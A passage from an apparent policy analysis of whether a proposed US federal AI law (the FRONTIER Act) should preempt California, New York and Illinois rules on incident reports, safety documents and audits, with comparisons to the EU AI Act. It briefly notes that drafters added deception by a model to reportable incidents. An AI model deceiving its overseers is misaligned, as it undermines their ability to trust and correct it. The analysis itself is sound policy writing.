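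A floor can leave duplicate forms and audits in place. One of the largest developers might need a federal compliance audit every year, a verifier's report every six months, and an Illinois audit. Duplicate incident reports are easier to avoid, because California, New York and Illinois can each accept compliance with an equivalent federal rule, and the July bill's 72-hour deadline matches New York's. If all three states used this option, a developer could send one full report to Washington, with copies for the states. But the states do not have to use it, and other states may pass laws without such an option.

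Congress could preempt only the format of reports. Every state would have to accept the federal form, perhaps with a few state-specific fields, but could still set a shorter deadline or cover more models. The July bill lets the Under Secretary prescribe a format, but it doesn't require one, or a case number for matching duplicate reports.

### What the five tests support

The tests give different answers for the three subjects that the July bill makes uniform.

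| | Incident reports | Safety documents | Audits and verification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must things connect? | Yes, to pool cases | Loosely, so readers can compare them | Yes, if states are to accept the same audit |
| Would a converter do? | Not in an emergency | Yes, one document can answer several laws | No, one auditor's judgment can't be translated into another's |
| Does one state's laxity harm others? | Yes | A little | Yes |
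| Do local needs or values differ? | On which harms count | On trade secrets | Hardly |
| Is the right answer known? | For the basic fields | No | No |
| What this supports | One format and a floor | A floor | One license, with room for extra questions |

The sponsors' revisions are good evidence against a federal ceiling on incident-reporting rules. According to Capitol Releases, they reworked the June draft over seven weeks of comments. They cut the reporting deadline from 15 days to 72 hours and added deception by a model to the list of reportable incidents. If Congress had passed the June draft, it would have overridden the better state rules for three years.

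National minimum standards also suit safety documents, because people in every state can read what any one state makes a developer publish. They would help where state law is weak. Bullock notes that xAI complies with SB 53 by publishing a framework that describes its safeguards only in general terms. The Under Secretary could require more than that and still let California go further.

The case for uniformity is strongest for audits. Every audit gives another team access to a developer's secrets, and separate state audits would examine the same laboratory. A state with a special concern could have the federally licensed verifier answer an additional question instead of sending its own auditor. A mistake by a single licensing office could affect the whole country, which is a reason to let verifiers use different methods as long as they report them fully.

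The best argument for a ceiling comes from Oates's principle that a government's territory should include everyone who receives the benefits or bears the burdens of its decisions. Developers usually release the same model nationwide. If California made them hold a model back, people in Ohio would lose its benefits without having had a vote. On this principle, frontier models should be regulated at the national level or higher. This is a serious objection to state bans on releasing models, but a much weaker one to the reports and audits that Section 9 covers, because they place almost no burden on people in Ohio.

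### The case for one rulebook

The sponsors of the June draft cited the need for more uniformity as one of their reasons for it, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office promised in its *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) to "elevate" the leading state laws on transparency and auditing to nationwide standards.

Bullock's stronger argument for federal rules is that if AI becomes a serious threat to national security, only the federal government will have the staff and legal powers to deal with it, and it can't build that expertise in a few months. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to bar foreigners from Anthropic's Fable 5, which in practice forced the company to withdraw the model from the public. Those controls were not designed for frontier AI. The FRONTIER Act would replace such improvisation with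 emergency orders that expire after 45 or 90 days and that a developer can challenge.

But Congress could create these powers without overriding any state law. Bullock himself considered the June draft harmful on balance because of its broad preemption. He would accept "one-to-one" preemption, in which Congress overrides state rules only on subjects where it supplies a federal rule. The July bill comes close to this, except for its gap for smaller models.

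The technology industry argues for preemption on economic grounds. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group, estimated in November 2025 that preempting state AI laws would improve the federal budget by about $600 billion through 2035. Its chief economist, Trevor Wagener, attributes about $561 billion of that to extra tax revenue, assuming that businesses would adopt AI faster and become more productive. If the government collects 17 cents in tax on each additional dollar of output, $561 billion in revenue requires about $3.3 trillion in extra output. That would be a very large effect for state AI laws to have, and Broadband Breakfast notes that the estimate rests on CCIA's own assumptions.

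Even if the estimate is right, it has little bearing on the FRONTIER Act. Wagener counted 131 state AI laws enacted in 2025, while Section 9 targets three laws that apply to a handful of very large developers. A hospital is unlikely to delay buying an AI system because the system's developer must file incident reports in both California and New York. It might well delay because of state rules on medical AI or privacy, but the July bill mostly leaves those alone.

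CCIA's better argument is that companies face a steady stream of new laws. State legislators introduced 1,134 AI bills in 2025, and a company has to track them all to find out which ones apply to it. When Connecticut passed a broad AI law in 2026, CCIA warned of "a fragmented regulatory environment" and asked the governor to veto it, but he signed it. Neither a federal floor on frontier safety nor the July version of Section 9 would address such laws.

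### The case for the states

In the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*, Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, which campaigns against the power of large technology companies, said that the June draft "replaces a state floor with a federal ceiling". The July bill addresses part of her complaint because its narrower preemption spares laws on child safety and consumer protection. But ARI points out that the July bill's preemption has no expiry date, unlike the June draft's.

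States have also supplied most of the ideas. Bullock found that the June draft took some of its transparency rules almost word for word from SB 53. Because California had been free to try the law first, Congress could copy one that worked, as Bryce would have predicted. Bullock also notes that state AI laws have been much easier to pass than federal ones. A permanent federal ceiling on state rules could therefore leave the country with the rules of 2026 long after they had stopped suiting the models.

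States have also converged without Congress. According to *The new frontier*, from IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, New York's rules at first differed markedly from California's, but an amendment brought them much closer. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus around published safety frameworks, and includes bills in Michigan and Massachusetts alongside the three state laws. This weakens the claim that only preemption can prevent fifty incompatible sets of rules. But similar definitions do not remove a developer's need to file three forms for the same incident.

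Anthropic has circulated a bill of its own, which Politico published in October 2026. It would override some state laws, let evaluators work without a license, and allow the government to block a model only by showing a court that a catastrophic risk was imminent, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). The best argument for dropping the license is that developers could hire evaluators without waiting for the government to approve some. Requiring a court's permission would protect developers from arbitrary decisions by officials. But unlicensed evaluators would bring back the problem Bullock sees in Illinois, and a court case could take too long in an emergency. Safety advocates called the bill weaker than the FRONTIER Act. Anthropic said the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

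The FRONTIER Act will expire with the current Congress in early January unless it passes first, so its sponsors will probably have to reintroduce it. Democrats will then control both chambers, according to Smith's *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (2026), and that may improve the chances of a federal minimum standard. President Trump could still veto the bill, and the White House has been skeptical of strict requirements on companies, according to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026).

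### One regulation for 27 countries

The EU's AI Act is closer to the July bill than to the November one. It is a regulation, so it applies in all 27 member countries without each having to pass its own version. Where it sets rules for developing or selling AI, member countries generally cannot add stricter ones. They have more freedom to regulate how AI is used. For example, a country may restrict facial recognition by the police more tightly than the Act does, or give workers more protection when employers use AI. Countries also set many of the penalties, within the Act's limits.

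A company that follows an official technical standard for high-risk systems is legally presumed to have met the corresponding requirement of the Act, but it may prove compliance another way. Experts can therefore update a method without amending the law. The FRONTIER Act leaves similar details to the Under Secretary, who could revise them without going back to Congress.

For outside testing, the EU relies on mutual recognition. Each country approves its own testing bodies under common criteria, and the other countries must accept those bodies' certificates. This spreads the work but lets a company look for the most lenient body in any of the 27 countries. A single American licensing office would prevent this search across jurisdictions, although developers could still look for the most lenient testing body it licenses.

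Europe's experience also supports ARI's worry about timing. The EU postponed the duties for high-risk AI systems partly because the technical standards were late, and member countries could do little on their own in the meantime. A government that wanted developers of those systems to start reporting serious incidents sooner would have had to persuade the European Parliament and most of the other governments. Under a federal floor, Illinois could do this by passing its own law.
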